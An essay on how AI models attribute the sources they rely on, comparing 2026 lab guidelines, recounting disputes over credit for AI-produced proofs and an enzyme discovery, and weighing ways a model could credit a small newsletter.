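OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes admitting doubt, and transparency could be stretched to include naming a source, but none of the five specifically addresses a model's obligations to the people whose work it uses. The 2025 versions had a rule about respecting creators and their intellectual property, illustrated with a request for song lyrics. A model that gives the bridge's date in its own words doesn't copy the newsletter's wording, so such a rule wouldn't require it to mention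 the newsletter.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks for calibrated confidence, open admission of ignorance and some scepticism toward unreliable websites. It also tells Claude to care about creators' rights and not to help infringe them, while accepting that brief quotation, analysis and parody can be legitimate. The closest guidance on credit is that Claude should work as a conscientious professional would, for example by following a good journalist's standards for sourcing when it helps a journalist. This leaves open how Claude should handle credit when someone simply wants to know how old a bridge is.

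Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. That ranking doesn't settle whether a model should name the newsletter, because the model could accept shutdown and stay within every limit on its autonomy either way. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and it plans a revision to guide development from 2027, so it has time to add a sentence on credit. Most cases would be covered by saying that if an answer rests on a single source and the model knows which one, the model should name it.

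### The credit disputes of autumn 2026

Three disputes in autumn 2026 concerned scientific findings, where credit matters far more than it does for a fact about a footbridge. In two, researchers had typed unpublished work into a company's AI tool and later saw that company announce a similar result. In the third, experts who reviewed a proof judged that it gave too little credit to earlier work.

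#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a famous problem about them by proving that the equations can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems. According to Buckmaster's account, which Willison (2026) summarizes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the pair had relied heavily on Claude and on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had a breakthrough on 15 August.

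OpenAI says it heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set its agents to work on the open ones. The agents had a proof four days later. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions, which held all the pair's drafts. He was told that the model hadn't looked up user data, and says he got no answer about training.

OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before it was public. But Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reported that the company first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI later investigated and said the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result, according to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research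 direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), which summarizes a report in *Science*.

Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took an approach similar to the pair's. OpenAI's mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used totally different means on the Euler equations, a simpler relative of Navier–Stokes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the approaches appeared to be different.

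The shared approach is weak evidence of copying, because neither side invented it. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the technique, called forcing, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) also traces Buckmaster and Alpöge's work to a programme that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had started. A model could have learned the technique from their papers. Both sides owe Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa credit, whatever happened to the Codex sessions.

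Nobody has established that OpenAI trained on the unpublished drafts, and Buckmaster didn't claim to have proof. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that it didn't, either. OpenAI's finding covers recent activity, while the project had run for most of a year, though the earlier sessions also came before the breakthrough. An independent auditor with access to the training data could search for the drafts, but finding them wouldn't show that they had affected the proof.

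OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted the effort. Willison compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone to send agents looking for it. Scholars have no standard way to cite a rumour, but they can record one in an acknowledgement. OpenAI says it offered to recognize the pair's priority in a joint announcement.

The two sides also disagreed about authorship. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, a newsletter on AI in science, reports Buckmaster's claim that Bubeck proposed that Buckmaster write up the Navier–Stokes result as sole author, without Alpöge, because Alpöge works at Anthropic. That would be hard to square with OpenAI's own principle, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, that attribution "should honestly reflect how a result was produced". In the same statement, OpenAI objected to people claiming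 authorship of proofs that AI had generated entirely. Whether the proposal conflicted with this position depends largely on what the paper would have said, since Buckmaster could have explained the agents' proof without claiming to have found it.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published an open letter. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, they criticized AI labs for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on understanding. They called the labs' incentives "severely misaligned" with what mathematics needs. Their complaint was about the system and doesn't settle who was right about the Codex sessions. A computer check of the proof can't settle that either, as the mathematician Olga Holtz pointed out in a post that Torres quotes.

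#### The CRISPR-like enzymes

On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre objected that a University of Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026) reports that he had worked on the enzyme system for four years and suspected that the discovery had drawn on that work.

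Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, and told *The New York Times* that its biology team can't access them. Mestre had no proof that the company had used the drafts and, according to CNN, didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided Claude's search more than Anthropic suggested, which is a separate question of how to divide credit between Claude and the scientists who directed it.

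Here too, no one has established that the model was trained on the unpublished work. Two groups that search DNA data for unusual repeats can find the same enzymes independently. Even then, the later group can acknowledge the earlier group's work once it learns of it, without implying that it copied anything.

The *Science* report that Research POP summarizes also describes a risk that exists even if a model memorizes no drafts. A company that analysed its users' conversations in bulk might see which problems were close to being solved. If only a handful of people work on a problem, removing their names may not hide who they are.

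#### Yang–Mills

The third complaint has the firmest support. OpenAI submitted a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts reviewed it and wrote in their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that the earlier work behind the construction "is not properly credited". They did not dispute the result. The theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak, so the committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

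An expert can make a judgement like this one without the training data, by comparing the proof with earlier work to see what it builds on, wherever the model picked it up. The committee plans to check every proof it assesses for fair attribution as well as correctness. It argued for holding such material back for a short, fixed period so that experts can publish their assessment with it. But it also thought that physicists as a whole should decide on such a policy, and until they do, the committee will release material without delay.

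Someone still has to supply the credits a chatbot leaves out. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that AI agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. The scientists who use them must disclose what the agents did and answer questions about the work. Baker also holds the company that runs an AI responsible for what it does, without judging whether the accusation against OpenAI is true. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot never mentions the newsletters it relies on, the complaint should go to its developer.

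### Three answers about the footbridge

Suppose a model has searched and has the newsletter article open. It could answer in any of these ways.

| Answer | For the user | For the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1958. Orrin Haskett, a local carpenter, built it." | Quick, but gives no way to check and no hint that the date has only one source | Nothing |
| "It opened in 1958, according to the Tenney County newsletter, which names Orrin Haskett as the builder. I found no second source." (with a link) | Just as direct, and easy to check | Recognition, and perhaps a visit |
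| "The Tenney County newsletter has an article on the bridge's history. You can find the date there." (with a link) | No date unless the user follows the link and the page still works | Recognition, and the best chance of a visit |

The third answer protects the newsletter's traffic by withholding the date the user asked for. If users behave as they did in Pew's study, many won't follow the link and so won't learn the date. The second answer loses the newsletter some visits but is better for nearly everyone. Its credit also tells the user that the date comes from only one source, which a careful model should disclose anyway.

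The model should give the year first, so that a user in a hurry can stop there. If the article is signed, the model can name the writer too, since crediting only the newsletter may leave out the person who did the research. If the user asks for just the year, the model can answer "1958 (Tenney County newsletter)". In a long answer that uses the article several times, one credit is enough if it's clear which facts it covers.

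### When credit is difficult

A model answering from memory often can't name the newsletter. It can still give the year and suggest where to check, which helps the user but gives the writer almost no credit. A developer could have the model search for the source before it answers, or publish a list of the sites the model was trained on. The European Union already requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. But under its template, large companies have to list only the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text collected, so a county newsletter would probably be left out.

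Some writers would rather not be named. For example, someone who described a village flood on a small forum under a pseudonym may not want a chatbot to send strangers there. A model should use the name the writer published under and never try to work out the real one. It can also credit the forum without naming the poster. If the fact itself is sensitive, such as where a rare bird nests, leaving out the source doesn't help, and the model should give a vaguer answer. The harder problem is that a model usually can't tell what a writer wants. A site can ask crawlers to stay away, but that request doesn't show whether the writer wants to avoid attention or to be paid.

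Sometimes the credit is in dispute. A model asked who solved the Navier–Stokes problem could answer that OpenAI announced a proof by its AI agents in September 2026, that the proof used an approach Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed, and that Buckmaster and Alpöge had released a related result on the Euler equations the night before. If the user wants more, the model can explain the disagreement over the Codex sessions. It shouldn't credit only one side just to keep the answer short.

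A model can also credit the right newsletter with the wrong date. The sentence "The Tenney County newsletter dates the bridge to 1958" is true only if the model has both the newsletter and the year right. If its confidence is 80% in the year and, independently, 85% in the newsletter, its confidence in the sentence should be only 68%. If the newsletter printed 1962, the sentence attributes the model's mistake to the newsletter's writer. When a model is confident enough in the year but not in the combination, it can state the year and the source separately: "I believe it opened in 1958. The Tenney County newsletter may have covered it, if you want to check."
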